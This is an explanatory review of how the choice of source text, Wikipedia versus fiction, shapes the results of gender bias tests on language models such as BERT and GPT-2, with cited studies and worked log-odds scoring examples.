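# How source text changes what a gender bias test finds: Wikipedia and fiction compared

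## What it means to test a language model for gender bias with real text

A gender bias test for a language model measures how the model's behaviour changes when gender changes and everything else stays the same. Researchers usually run such tests on sentences. They hide a word such as "he" or "she", or swap it for its counterpart, and compare the probabilities the model gives the two versions. Some researchers write the sentences themselves, while others take them from existing text, such as Wikipedia articles or novels. The subject matter of that text then determines which situations the test covers. Encyclopedias, for example, contain a lot about careers and very little about arguments at home. A test made from Wikipedia therefore covers different situations from one made from fiction, and the two may produce different results for the same model.

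### Probabilities of words

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to words, given the words around them. After "The nurse picked up the phone because", a model might give "she" a probability of 0.3 and "he" 0.1, and spread the rest over thousands of other words. It learns these probabilities from a large body of text, its training corpus. The training program repeatedly has the model predict a missing word from the corpus, then adjusts the model to make the real word more probable.

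Most well-known language models, including the GPT series, predict the next word from the words to its left. A masked language model instead fills in a hidden word anywhere in a sentence, using the text on both sides. The standard example is Google's BERT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained it by picking 15% of the word pieces in each passage at random and having the model recover them.

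In the sentence "After the operation ___ thanked the nurses and drove home," a next-word model predicts the blank from "After the operation" alone, while a masked model also uses the words after the blank. To test a next-word model for bias using the whole sentence, a researcher has to compute the sentence's probability twice, once with "he" and once with "she", and compare the two. With BERT, a masked model, the researcher can compare both words in a single prediction at the blank. This convenience helps explain why researchers still test a model as old as BERT, as *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) does by masking gendered words and occupations in turn.

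### What counts as gender bias

Stańczak and Augenstein (2021) reviewed 304 papers in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* and give the usual definition of gender bias as systematic, unequal treatment based on gender. A language model is biased in this sense if its behaviour differs systematically when only gender changes. A model will probably favour either "he" or "she" in any one sentence, so evidence of bias has to come from a preference that recurs over hundreds of sentences. Nearly all of this research compares only masculine and feminine words and so leaves out non-binary people, which Stańczak and Augenstein count among the field's main failings.

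"Bias" in this literature covers at least three distinct things. A *stereotyped association* ties a gender to particular subjects, so that, for example, the probability of "she" goes up when "nurse" replaces "engineer". An *unequal default* is a lean towards one gender, usually male, whatever the subject. *Harm in use* is the harm to people that results from using the model.

A language model's default tilt toward masculine pronouns is easy to mistake for a stereotype about occupations. *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models* (Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun, 2022) gave several sizes of GPT-2 only the marker that opens a document and measured which pronouns were most likely to come first. In every size, masculine pronouns were the most probable and feminine ones the least. The paper then replaced the occupations in short test sentences with the word "person". In the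 largest model of that comparison, the average gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" fell from 0.175 to 0.131, so about three quarters of the apparent occupational bias remained when the sentences named no occupation.

*Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (Belem, Seshadri and colleagues, 2024) goes further by testing models on pairs of sentences, one masculine and one feminine, that otherwise contain no words strongly associated with either gender. In one pair, roughly "We appreciate that he's here" and "We appreciate that she's here", 22 of 28 models gave the masculine version the higher probability. Across whole sets of such pairs, the models gave both versions similar probabilities in only 9% to 41% of cases, where "similar" means that neither version was more than 1.65 times as probable as the other.

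Defaults and stereotypes can also vary independently, so a single bias score would obscure the difference between them. Levy, Lazar and Stanovsky (2021), in *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation*, scored translation systems on both. When the system Opus-MT translated into Russian, its accuracy on gender was 47 points higher for men than for women, while the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical roles was 17 points. In Czech, the two gaps were 26 and 24 points.

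A pronoun test measures a model's probabilities and does not directly measure harm. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) divides harm into representational harm, such as stereotyping or demeaning a group, and allocational harm, where people lose out on jobs, services or other opportunities. Amazon's abandoned recruiting engine, which marked down graduates of women's colleges, is an example of allocational harm. A high probability for "he" after "engineer" is a reason to check a hiring tool built on the model, but it does not show that the tool discriminates.

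### Where the sentences come from

The oldest way to test a model for gender bias is to write the test sentences. A template test uses short sentences with slots, such as "[person] is [trait]", which the researcher fills with gendered words and with occupations or character traits. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) still treats this as the standard approach to masked models. A handful of templates yields thousands of sentences, and because the wording within a template stays fixed, any difference in the results must come from the words in the slots.

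The wording of a template can greatly change the result, however. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, ran the template above on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and found that about 22% of positive traits leaned towards men. The figure rose to 67% with "was" in place of "is" and fell to 6% with "can be described as", although the three phrasings describe the same kinds of people. The templates that Alnegheimish and colleagues tested are more relevant here because they vary the situation. Averaged over the same list of professions, "he" was four times as probable as "she" after "The [profession] drove because", but only one and a half times as probable after "The [profession] cried because". The professions were the same, so the difference came from the situation, which the researcher makes up in a template test.

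A second approach is to pay crowd workers to write the test sentences. *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) had American workers write sentences with a blank, such as "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", and supply a stereotypical word to fill it ("soft"), an anti-stereotypical one ("determined") and a meaningless one ("fish"). *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) collected 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as a pair about a surprising discovery by a female or male astrophysicist. These sentences are more varied than templates, but they cover only what the writers already recognise as stereotypes, which Nangia and colleagues acknowledge about their own set.

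A test can also use sentences that people wrote for other purposes. The text they come from is the test's *source corpus*. Levy and colleagues searched Wikipedia, abstracts from the medical database PubMed, and research papers on Covid-19 for sentences in which a pronoun refers to a person named by profession. They found about 108,000, averaging 31 words each, compared with 14 in the best-known set of sentences that researchers wrote for the same purpose. Automatic collection introduced errors, and when human readers checked a sample, the pronoun and the person matched as intended in only 85% of cases.

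Nobody chose the mix of subjects in that collection, and it differs sharply between the sources. Only 7% of the Wikipedia sentences concern a role that the researchers classed as neutral, compared with 68% of the PubMed sentences. If a model relies heavily on occupational stereotypes, the Wikipedia portion would therefore offer far more opportunities to detect this. The PubMed sentences come from medical abstracts, which belong to a different *domain* (a kind of text with its own subjects and style) from novels, but the comparison shows how much the choice of source can determine before anyone runs a model.

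Using real sentences can also change the size of the measured bias. When Alnegheimish and colleagues replaced their templates with prompts adapted from Wikipedia, the average gap between "he" and "she" in GPT-2 fell from 0.14–0.18 to 0.04–0.06. The prompts were not quite natural text, because they had shortened the sentences and added words like "where" to get the model to produce a pronoun. They warn against treating either result as more accurate.

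### Testing a model and auditing a text

*Data-centric bias detection* means looking for a model's biases with sentences taken from a corpus, so that the test covers whatever the corpus contains. In a template test, the researcher starts with a suspected bias, say about nurses and engineers, and writes sentences to check for it. A researcher working from a corpus instead collects the sentences in which a gendered word could be swapped for its counterpart, runs them all through the model, and only then looks for subjects where the model tends to give one gender's words a higher probability. This can reveal associations that nobody had thought to test, but only in situations that appear in the corpus.

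Data-centric bias detection gives a language model real sentences and measures its responses, so the findings are about the model. It is easy to confuse with a corpus audit, which also starts with text and ends in a statement about gender, but whose findings are about the text. For example, *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Learning Data Sets* (2020) examines nineteenth-century fiction and ten years of *The Guardian*, and finds Victorian ideas of gender in the fiction. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias* (2024) measures how often women and men appear in a corpus, so that developers can correct an imbalance before training. Such findings are about the text even when a researcher uses a language model to measure it. Wikipedia and fiction do portray women and men differently, but a model's response to sentences from either source still has to be measured.

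### Training corpus and source corpus

A body of text can thus affect a bias result in two ways, which are often confused. Developers who change the training corpus get a different model, while testers who change the source corpus give the same model different inputs.

In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Different Corpora*, Babaeianjelodar, Lorenz and colleagues (2020) trained BERT further on different datasets and gave each resulting model the same test. The test measured how strongly the model's internal representations of 320 profession words lined up with the difference between words like "he" and "she". The original model scored 0.0509. Further training on online comments labelled by gender raised the score to 0.1271, while training on questions and passages from Wikipedia gave 0.0519 and training on sentences from fiction books gave 0.0753. The Wikipedia and fiction scores come from two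 different models, so they don't show that fiction "reveals" more bias in BERT. They are also weak evidence about the effects of training on each kind of text, because the Wikipedia dataset had over 100,000 lines and the fiction dataset had 636, and the two taught different tasks.

To study the effect of the source corpus, a researcher needs to test one fixed model on sentences from two sources. BERT suits this well because it was trained on both kinds of text. Its training corpus combined about 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia with 800 million words from BookCorpus, which *Subspace Chronicles* (2023) describes as some 11,000 books in 16 genres, much of it fiction. If BERT's gender bias differs between Wikipedia sentences and sentences from novels, the difference can't be explained by a complete lack of training on one of the two. However, BERT was trained on about three times as much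 text from Wikipedia as from books. Some test sentences may also come from pages in its training data, in which case its choice of pronoun may partly reflect memorization.

Running both kinds of text through one model is technically simple. *GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2025) did it with BERT and six other models, but used pronoun sentences derived from BookCorpus for gender and Wikipedia sentences for race and religion, so it does not compare the two sources on gender. Its pronoun sentences also have a right answer. In "Alice explained the vision as best ___ could", the name indicates the pronoun, so a high probability for "she" shows that the model has understood the sentence. In a bias test, the rest of the sentence has to leave the gender open.

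### One line from a biography, one from a novel

Either "he" or "she" could fill the blank in these two invented sentences. The first could come from an encyclopedia: "Marsh joined the chemistry faculty in 1974, and in 1988 ___ became head of the department." The second could come from a novel: "Marsh folded the letter and hoped nobody could tell that ___ had been crying."

The biography line can show whether a model connects science and seniority with men, but not how it treats grief, shame, or the wish to hide them. The novel line can show whether the model connects crying with women, but it would not reveal even a strong bias about professors. Suppose a model makes "he" four times as probable as "she" in the biography and the two equally probable in the novel. A tester who used only the novel would report no lean towards men and miss the marked one in the biography.

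Both reports would be correct about their own sentence, but neither would explain why the results differ. The model may associate heads of department with men. It may have a general default towards "he" that the mention of crying cancels out. Or it may respond to encyclopedic style, such as the use of dates and appointments, regardless of what the person in the sentence is doing. Because the two sentences differ in both subject and style, comparing them cannot show which explanation is right. To find out, a researcher would also need a sentence from a novel about someone becoming head of a department and one from an encyclopedia about someone in tears.

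## How Wikipedia and fiction write about women and men

A researcher who collects test sentences in bulk mostly gets what is common in the source corpus, so Wikipedia will usually supply few sentences about people in tears, and novels few about heads of department. Studies of how Wikipedia and fiction portray women and men give a fair idea of what is common in each. Nearly all of them examine one kind of text at a time, and their methods differ, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

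### Wikipedia

Men outnumber women in English Wikipedia's biographies by about five to one. In *Wikigender*, Bolón Brun and colleagues (2022) collected the opening summaries of 1,383,430 biographies, 16.58% of them about women. They sorted the 100 most common occupations into ten fields. Sport was the largest, followed by the arts and politics. Men were the majority in every field except modelling, which had five women for each man.

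Bolón Brun and colleagues also checked whether summaries of women's and men's biographies differ in wording when the occupations match. They drew a sample of 187,698 biographies with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, and trained a simple statistical model to predict a person's gender from the common words in the summary. Using adjectives alone, the model was right 54.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Adding nouns raised this to 62.9%, so the summaries differ more in what they are about than in how they describe people. "Marriage", "model" and "dancer" were among the strongest predictors that a person was a woman, and "war", "officer" and "footballer" were among the strongest for men. Grouped by topic, the words that predicted women related mainly to family, and those that predicted men related mainly to business and sport.

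The adjectives are harder to interpret. Bolón Brun and colleagues report that the ones most typical of women are mostly positive, such as "beautiful" and "creative", while most of those typical of men are negative. But the men's list has only five words, and two of them, "offensive" and "defensive", probably describe positions on the field, since many of the biographies are about athletes.

Family life also turns up in the parts of women's biographies that are supposed to be about work. The actors Loretta Young and Grant Withers eloped in 1930, and Wikipedia put the elopement under "Career" on her page and under "Personal Life" on his. Sun and Peng (2021), in *Men Are Elected, Women Are Married*, looked for this pattern in 4,425 Career sections and 3,429 Personal Life sections about celebrities in eight occupations. They used software to pick out the words for events, usually verbs, and compared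 equal numbers of women and men within each occupation. Their measure was an odds ratio:

odds ratio of an event = (its count in men's sections ÷ the count of all other events there) ÷ (the same fraction for women's sections)

A value above 1 means the event is more typical of men. The software might have detected some events better for one gender, so Sun and Peng also ran it on sentences with swapped names and pronouns and corrected the counts where its performance differed.

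Among writers, the five events most typical of women's Career sections included "divorce", "marriage" and "wedding", while the men's five included "argue", "election" and "protest". The contrast was similar among actors, with "divorce" and "wedding" for women and "arrest", "war" and "trial" for men. These events were among the most frequent 10% for the gender in question. The pattern did not hold in every occupation. Among artists, for example, the women's list began with "paint" and "exhibit". All eight occupations are in entertainment, the arts or cooking, so the results may not apply to Wikipedia's scientists or politicians.

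This matters to anyone who sorts test sentences by *context category* (what a sentence is about, such as work, family, emotion or the body). A sentence from a Career section may well be about a marriage, especially if the section is about a woman.

Outside biographies, Wikipedia often treats men as the default. In *Assessing Gender Bias in Wikipedia*, Falenska and Çetinoğlu (2021) searched about six million English articles and found 75,310 with a word such as "women" or "male" in the title. They removed the gendered word from each title and looked for matching articles about the other gender and about the topic in general. In 4,438 cases, Wikipedia had an article about women and a general one, but none about men. The reverse occurred only 155 times. Most of the 4,438 cases were about sport, and the "general" article was often about men. For example, "Finland national football team" is about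 the men's team, while the article on the women's team has "women's" in its title. Falenska and Çetinoğlu found the same imbalance in the German, Polish and Turkish editions.

Such articles are hard to use in a bias test because researchers usually find test sentences by searching for gendered words. A sentence about "the national team" has none, even if everyone on the team is a man. A test built this way would miss some of the text where Wikipedia's male default is strongest.

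### Fiction

The most detailed numbers on fiction come from amateur writing. In *Shirtless and Dangerous*, Fast, Vachovsky and Bernstein (2016) analysed 1.8 billion words from about 600,000 stories on Wattpad, where people publish their own writing. They extracted 42 million verbs with "he" or "she" as the subject, and 4.3 million adjectives that described male or female characters. Paid workers sorted the 2,000 most common verbs and adjectives into sixteen categories that earlier research had linked to stereotypes, such as "violent", "submissive" and "domestic".

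The stories used 1.24 masculine pronouns for every feminine one. After adjusting for this, Fast and colleagues found that words for strength were clearly more associated with male characters (odds ratio 2.02), and words for weakness (1.73), submissiveness (1.66), childishness (1.54) and fear (1.46) with female ones. Other stereotypes barely appeared. Emotional words were only slightly more associated with female characters (1.03), and violent words with male ones (1.10). Words for beauty were slightly more associated with men (1.06), who were often described as "hot" or "gorgeous". All of these differences were statistically significant, but even trivial differences can be significant in a corpus this large.

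The direction of a stereotype sometimes depended on the genre. In action stories and science fiction, emotional words were more typical of men, apparently because strong feelings tended to follow fights and men did most of the fighting. Women were angrier than men in "chick lit", and sexual words were more typical of women in adventure stories and historical fiction. The author's gender made almost no difference. The odds ratios for individual words in stories by women and stories by men had a correlation of 0.98. Someone building a test from these stories would therefore need to consider genre more carefully than the author's gender.

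When a text was written also matters. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Learning Data Sets*, Leavy and colleagues compared 16,426 volumes of nineteenth-century fiction with articles from *The Guardian* between 2009 and 2018. They used *word embeddings*, lists of numbers that a program learns from a corpus so that words with similar surroundings get similar numbers. In the fiction, the average similarity to emotion words was 0.101 for "women" and 0.056 for "men". In *The Guardian* the two were nearly equal, at 0.078 for "women" and 0.089 for "men". In the fiction, "women" was also close to "love", "flirt" and "adore", while "men" was close to "leader", "warrior" and "commander".

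Yet Leavy and colleagues report that feminine pronouns made up a distinctly higher share of gendered pronouns in the novels than in *The Guardian*, where the share rose from 20% in 2009 to 30% in 2018. A corpus can therefore mention women often and still stereotype them heavily. Because the two corpora differ in period as well as in type of text, the comparison cannot show that fiction itself links women to emotion. Emotional words were almost evenly split between women and men in the Wattpad stories, which suggests that fiction does not have to make this link.

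BERT's training corpus contains a different kind of fiction. In *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, Bandy and Vincent (2021) obtained the original files of BookCorpus and found that only 7,185 of its 11,038 books were distinct. The researchers who assembled the corpus took all of the books from Smashwords, a website for self-published e-books, choosing free ones of at least 20,000 words. Romance made up 26.1% of the collection, compared with 16.0% of the whole website. Fantasy made up 13.6% and science fiction 7.5%. There were 600 books in the vampire category and 330 in the "literature" category.

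"Fiction" in the description of a bias test could mean very different kinds of text. A test built from Victorian novels would contain a style and a view of women that were rare in BookCorpus, the books BERT was trained on, while one built from recent self-published romances would closely resemble those books. Calling both "the fiction domain" hides a difference that may be as large as the one between fiction and Wikipedia.

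### Models trained on different domains

Several studies have trained models on text from different domains and compared the results. They show whether the domains differ enough to affect what a model learns, although they vary the training corpus rather than the source corpus of a test.

Many of these studies measure bias in word embeddings with the Word Embedding Association Test. To check whether men are linked to careers and women to family, for example, a researcher takes a list of career words, such as "salary" and "office", and a list of family words, such as "wedding" and "parents". Each word *w* on either list gets a score:

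s(*w*) = average similarity of *w* to masculine words − average similarity of *w* to feminine words

The effect size, *d*, is the average score of the career words minus the average score of the family words, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. A positive value means the career words are closer to the masculine words than the family words are. The maximum is about 2.

*Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings across Domains* (Chaloner and Maldonado, 2019) applies five tests of this kind to embeddings from news, Twitter, medical papers and GAP, a small corpus of Wikipedia passages with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. The news embeddings linked men to careers, maths, science, intelligence and strength, with effect sizes between 0.89 and 1.37. In the Twitter embeddings, only the link with careers was statistically significant (effect size 1.31). In the medical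 embeddings, the link between men and careers was not significant, and the maths effect was reversed, with maths words closer to the feminine side than arts words were.

The Wikipedia results are the least reliable of the four corpora. GAP, the Wikipedia corpus, had the largest effect size for careers, at 1.44, but its vocabulary was only 7,400 words. It was missing 39 of the 50 words in the test comparing intelligence and appearance. Chaloner and Maldonado also trained the GAP embeddings with a different algorithm from the others, so the differences may not come from the text alone.

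Lauscher and Glavaš (2019), in *Are We Consistently Biased?*, avoided that problem by comparing embeddings from a single algorithm, GloVe, trained on Wikipedia, general web pages and tweets. The link between male names and careers had an effect size of 1.8 for Wikipedia, 1.9 for web pages and 1.2 for tweets. For the link between men and maths, the figures were 1.2, 1.1 and −0.2, though the last was not significant. Lauscher and Glavaš were surprised that tweets showed less bias than Wikipedia. They also found that the algorithm can matter as much as the text. When they trained four algorithms on the same Wikipedia text, the effect size for men and science ranged from 0.39 to 1.30.

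Neither of these comparisons includes fiction. Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, studied only fiction and compared it across decades. They assembled BookPAGE, a corpus of 593 bestselling novels from 1950 to 2019. They then fine-tuned three language models, Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mixtral 8x7B, on each decade's novels separately. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller body of text. They asked the resulting seven versions of each model to complete sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is...".

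Llama 3 named a woman as the CEO in 8% of its answers after training on novels from the 1950s, and in 22% after training on those from the 2010s. The share naming a man fell from 60% to 42%, and most of the remaining answers gave no clear gender. Each version of the model answered the question only 50 times, so the rise is from 4 women to 11. The rise was not steady, as the share naming a woman was 4% for both the 1960s and the 1980s.

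Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from the books, partly because the three models ended up with similar associations. All three made the nurse a woman in about 70% of answers. But a model might well have linked nurses to women before it was trained on any of the novels, and the models disagreed on some questions. The top physics student was a woman in 47% of Gemini's answers but only 15% of Mixtral's. The change between decades is better evidence, since each version of Llama 3 started from the same model and only the novels differed. The experiment did not compare novels with encyclopedia text, so it cannot show whether training on novels makes a model more biased than training on Wikipedia does.

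### Does biased text produce a biased model?

The bias in a text only loosely predicts the bias of a model trained on it, so researchers cannot reliably judge a model by reading its training corpus. When Babaeianjelodar and colleagues gave BERT further training on different datasets, online comments that included abuse about gender, race and religion raised its bias score only from 0.0509 to 0.0628, while sentences from books and articles about linguistics raised it to 0.0963. When they read the abusive comments, they found that most were about race or sexuality, so the dataset's reputation was a poor guide to its effect on gender bias.

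A text can also include a stereotype to criticise it. Leavy and colleagues found the phrase "female hysteria" in *The Guardian* from 2018, where it may well have come from articles about sexism. A program that learns only from which words occur together could still learn to associate women with hysteria.

The most direct check is to remove the bias from a text and see whether the model improves. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, did this for gender, religion and age. They listed words for each group and measured how often each group appeared. They filtered out sentences that expressed stereotypes, and evened out the numbers by adding copies of other sentences with the group changed, for instance from "he" to "she". This reduced the stereotypes and the imbalance in the text. But when they fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters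 on the cleaned text, the models did not consistently do better on standard bias tests.

This does not show that the content of training text is irrelevant. The models had already learned from enormous amounts of uncleaned text, and a little fine-tuning may not have undone that. The tests may also have measured something other than what the cleaning removed. Görge and colleagues also point out that fine-tuning can change a bias score even when the data is uncleaned. A fair experiment therefore has to compare a model trained on the cleaned text with one trained on the same text before cleaning, which many earlier studies did not do.

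Other work suggests that models do not simply copy the associations in their training corpus. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examines systems that translate speech into languages where many words have masculine and feminine forms. In 87.8% of the cases where one system chose a feminine form in Spanish, the masculine form of that word was more common in its training data. This is partly because masculine forms were more common overall, but a system that followed the data word by word would not have behaved this way.

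The way a model learns also affects which pronouns it chooses. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compares masked and next-word models trained on identical text. Given sentences about people in various occupations, both kinds leaned towards masculine pronouns, but the masked models chose gender-neutral ones much more often.

### Subjects common in one domain and rare in the other

Studies of Wikipedia and fiction are therefore a good guide to which situations each can supply for a test, though not to how a model will respond. The table lists context categories that are probably much more common in one than in the other. No study here counted the same categories in both, so "measured" means only that researchers counted the subject, or words for it, in the domain where it is common. Its rarity in the other domain is an inference in every row. The table omits family because it is common in both, but Wikipedia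 mostly covers it by giving the dates of marriages, births and divorces, while a novel can show a couple arguing over breakfast.

| Context category | Common in | Rare in | Basis for "common" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sporting careers | Wikipedia | Fiction | Measured: the largest field among biographies (Bolón Brun and colleagues) |
| Politics and public office | Wikipedia | Fiction | Measured: the third-largest field among biographies (Bolón Brun and colleagues) |
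| Degrees, appointments and promotions | Wikipedia | Fiction | Not measured |
| Courtship and sexual attraction | Fiction | Wikipedia | Measured by genre: romance is 26.1% of BookCorpus (Bandy and Vincent) |
| Fear, laughter and other feelings as they happen | Fiction | Wikipedia | Measured: "shriek", "giggle" and "whimper" are among the 2,000 most common verbs and adjectives on Wattpad (Fast and colleagues) |
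| Physical appearance | Fiction | Wikipedia | Measured: "cute", "hot" and "attractive" are on the same list (Fast and colleagues) |
| Private thoughts and secrets | Fiction | Wikipedia | Not measured |

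## How a corpus is turned into a gender bias test

To turn a corpus into a gender bias test, a researcher selects sentences about a person, removes whatever gives away the person's gender, measures whether the model prefers masculine or feminine words, and averages the results. The kind of text affects every one of these steps. Two invented sentences, one in the style of an encyclopedia and one in the style of a novel, illustrate the procedure:

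- **Encyclopedia:** "Helen Marwood joined the Geological Survey in 1961, and in 1970 she became its director."
- **Novel:** "Daniel shut the kitchen door behind him, and only then did he begin to cry."

### Selecting sentences

The easiest sentences to use mention one person and contain a pronoun that clearly refers to that person. Both examples qualify. Encyclopedia biographies contain many such sentences because their pronouns often refer to the article's subject.

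Most of these people are men, however. Webster, Recasens and colleagues (2018), in *Mind the GAP*, searched Wikipedia for passages in which a pronoun could refer to either of two named people. They found nine masculine passages for every feminine one and had to oversample the feminine ones to balance the two. Many of the feminine pronouns referred to characters in films and television.

The original gender matters even if the tester later hides it, because the rest of the sentence stays the same. If nine in ten sentences originally described men, the test mostly covers situations in which Wikipedia describes men.

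Novels cause different problems. A scene often has several characters, and "she" may refer to someone last named a page earlier. Dialogue mostly refers to people as "I" and "you", which don't show gender, so the tester has nothing to hide. A tester can take longer passages to include the missing names, but every extra sentence may add another clue to gender. Extra text can also change the result by itself. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026), a preceding sentence made pronoun probabilities unstable in every model tested.

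Passages from the two domains should therefore be about equally long, but by default they are not. The Wikipedia texts that Drechsel and Herbold prepared average about 400 words, and their BookCorpus texts average about 17.

### Removing other clues to gender

A model that reads "Helen" will choose "she" regardless of what it associates with directors. The tester therefore has to remove names, titles and any other words that reveal the person's gender. In biographies, these include maiden names, women's teams and awards such as "Best Actress". In novels, they include "Mr", "my lady" and other characters' references to "your husband". In the two examples, the tester can replace both "Helen Marwood" and "Daniel" with "Marwood". Even this may not be neutral, since using only a surname for a character in a novel may suggest a man.

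Some words are only associated with one gender. "Kitchen" does not settle anyone's gender, and the test should detect a model's tendency to connect it with women. But such words can mislead a tester about the cause of a result, because they affect the model even when they have little to do with the person.

Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, measured how mentioning 124 stereotypically masculine or feminine things affects the pronoun a model predicts. In some sentences a person used the thing ("Someone shopped at a flower shop"), and in others the thing was only nearby ("Someone walked past a flower shop"). They compared each sentence with a control that left the thing out. In four next-word models, sentences where the person used the thing moved the log-odds of the next pronoun towards the stereotyped gender by 0.81 on average. Sentences where it was only nearby moved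 them by 0.66, or 81% as much. So if a model gives "she" a higher probability than "he" in the novel sentence, the kitchen door may be as much the cause as the crying.

A tester who wants to measure only the model's default can remove associated words too. Belem and colleagues did this by giving each word *w* a score:

δ(*w*) = PMI(*w*, "she") − PMI(*w*, "he")

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words appear near each other than chance would predict. Belem and colleagues counted words in the Pile, a large collection of training text, and dropped any sentence containing a word whose score was too far from zero.

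At one setting, the filter kept only about 26% of WinoBias, a well-known set of handwritten sentences about occupations. Long sentences are more likely to contain at least one gendered word, so a corpus with long sentences would lose more of them.

### Hiding or swapping the gendered words

With a masked model, the tester hides the pronoun and reads the model's probabilities for "he" and "she". The encyclopedia sentence becomes "Marwood joined the Geological Survey in 1961, and in 1970 ___ became its director." The sentence from the novel has two pronouns, and if "him" stayed visible, the model would almost certainly predict "he", so the tester can hide both and score only the second.

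The alternative is a *gender swap*, which changes all the gendered words and nothing else. The sentence from the novel then has two versions, one with "him" and "he" and the other with "her" and "she". A program can do most of this with a dictionary of word pairs, but "her" sometimes corresponds to "his" and sometimes to "him". Belem and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the sentences where a direct replacement did not work.

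Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*, checked 500 sentences whose gendered words had been swapped using a dictionary and found errors in 22. Most involved a name that no longer matched its pronoun, as in a baseball report where Onelki Garcia became "she". They used the sentences to train a model, where an error rate of 4.4% may do little harm. In a test, such errors could push the result in one direction, because the mismatch always makes the swapped version less natural than the original, and most Wikipedia originals are masculine. A model could then appear to favour men only because of the mismatched names.

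Swaps can also make an encyclopedia sentence false. Kocijan, Camburu and Lukasiewicz (2020), in *The Gap on GAP*, warn that swapped Wikipedia text may describe men giving birth or turn historical women into men. A model that has memorized the facts would give the false version a lower probability, and that difference would not reflect a stereotype. This is less of a problem in fiction because most of its characters never existed.

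### Scoring a masked model

The *log-odds score* compares the probabilities of the two words in the same place:

log-odds score = log [ p(he | context) / p(she | context) ]

Here p(he | context) is the probability of "he" given the rest of the sentence. The score is positive if "he" is more probable, negative if "she" is more probable, and zero if the two are equally probable. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 means "he" is twice as probable as "she".

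A positive score may reflect only the model's general preference for "he". Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, corrected for this by having BERT fill in the pronoun twice. In the sentence "___ is a programmer", they hid only the pronoun, and then they hid "programmer" as well. The second result shows what BERT prefers when it knows only the shape of the sentence. In terms of log-odds, their correction is:

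corrected score = log [ p(he | context) / p(she | context) ] − log [ p(he | neutral context) / p(she | neutral context) ]

After this correction, BERT still associated 88.5% of job titles from well-paid posts in a Maryland county more strongly with "he" than with "she". But it did the same for about 80% of positive character traits and 79% of negative ones, which suggests that the correction did not fully remove BERT's general preference for "he".

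The table applies both formulas to the example sentences. All the probabilities are invented, including the neutral-context values of 0.48 for "he" and 0.30 for "she".

| Invented values | Encyclopedia sentence | Novel sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "he" | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Probability of "she" | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| "He" divided by "she" | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Log-odds score | 1.39 | −0.22 |
| Log-odds in the neutral context | 0.47 | 0.47 |
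| Corrected score | 0.92 | −0.69 |

The correction reduces the masculine lean in the encyclopedia sentence and increases the feminine lean in the novel sentence. The difference between them stays at 1.61 because the tester subtracted the same number from both.

This would change if each sentence had its own neutral context, as each template does in Kurita and colleagues' method. Suppose the tester hid the content words in each example and found "he" three times as probable as "she" in the rest of the encyclopedia sentence, and the two pronouns equally probable in the rest of the novel sentence. The corrected scores would be 0.29 and −0.22, only 0.51 apart. Correcting sentence by sentence removes any preference due to encyclopedic style, so a tester who wants to know whether style matters should use one neutral context for both domains.

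The score also assumes that the blank calls for a pronoun. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) checks this for templates by adding the probabilities of "he" and "she". The same check here gives sums of 0.75 and 0.90. If the sum were 0.01, the score would compare two words to which the model gave almost no probability.

### Scoring a next-word model

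Because a next-word model predicts the pronoun before it reaches "cry", the tester has to compare the probabilities of the whole novel sentence in both versions. For a sentence S with words w₁ to w_T, the logarithm of the probability is:

log p(S) = log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(w_T | w₁, …, w_T−1)

The model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and the tester adds up the logarithms of these probabilities for each version. The score is log p(masculine version) − log p(feminine version). The words before the first gendered word have the same probability in both versions, so they don't affect the score.

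Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "him" is twice as probable as "her" after "Marwood shut the kitchen door behind". The later "he" or "she" matches the earlier pronoun, so it is equally probable in both versions. But "cry" has a probability of 0.02 in the masculine version and 0.05 in the feminine one. If the other words make no difference, the masculine version is 2 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.8 times as probable as the feminine version, for a score of −0.22, even though the first pronoun alone would have shown a preference for men.

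In the encyclopedia sentence, "he" might be three times as probable as "she" after "in 1970", and "director" might have a probability of 0.04 after "he" and 0.03 after "she". The masculine version is then 3 × 1.33 = 4 times as probable as the feminine one, for a score of 1.39. The numbers are invented so that both scores match the masked model's, but the two methods do estimate the same quantity. The versions differ only in their gendered words, so the ratio of their probabilities equals the ratio of the probabilities of the masculine and feminine words given the rest of the sentence. A masked model estimates that ratio directly at the blank.

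Some researchers also divide by the number of words or word pieces. Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *EuroGEST*, did this when testing 24 language models in 30 languages. They then converted the difference between the two versions into a masculine rate between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no preference. They compared each stereotype's rate with the model's average because the models differed in their default preference for masculine forms.

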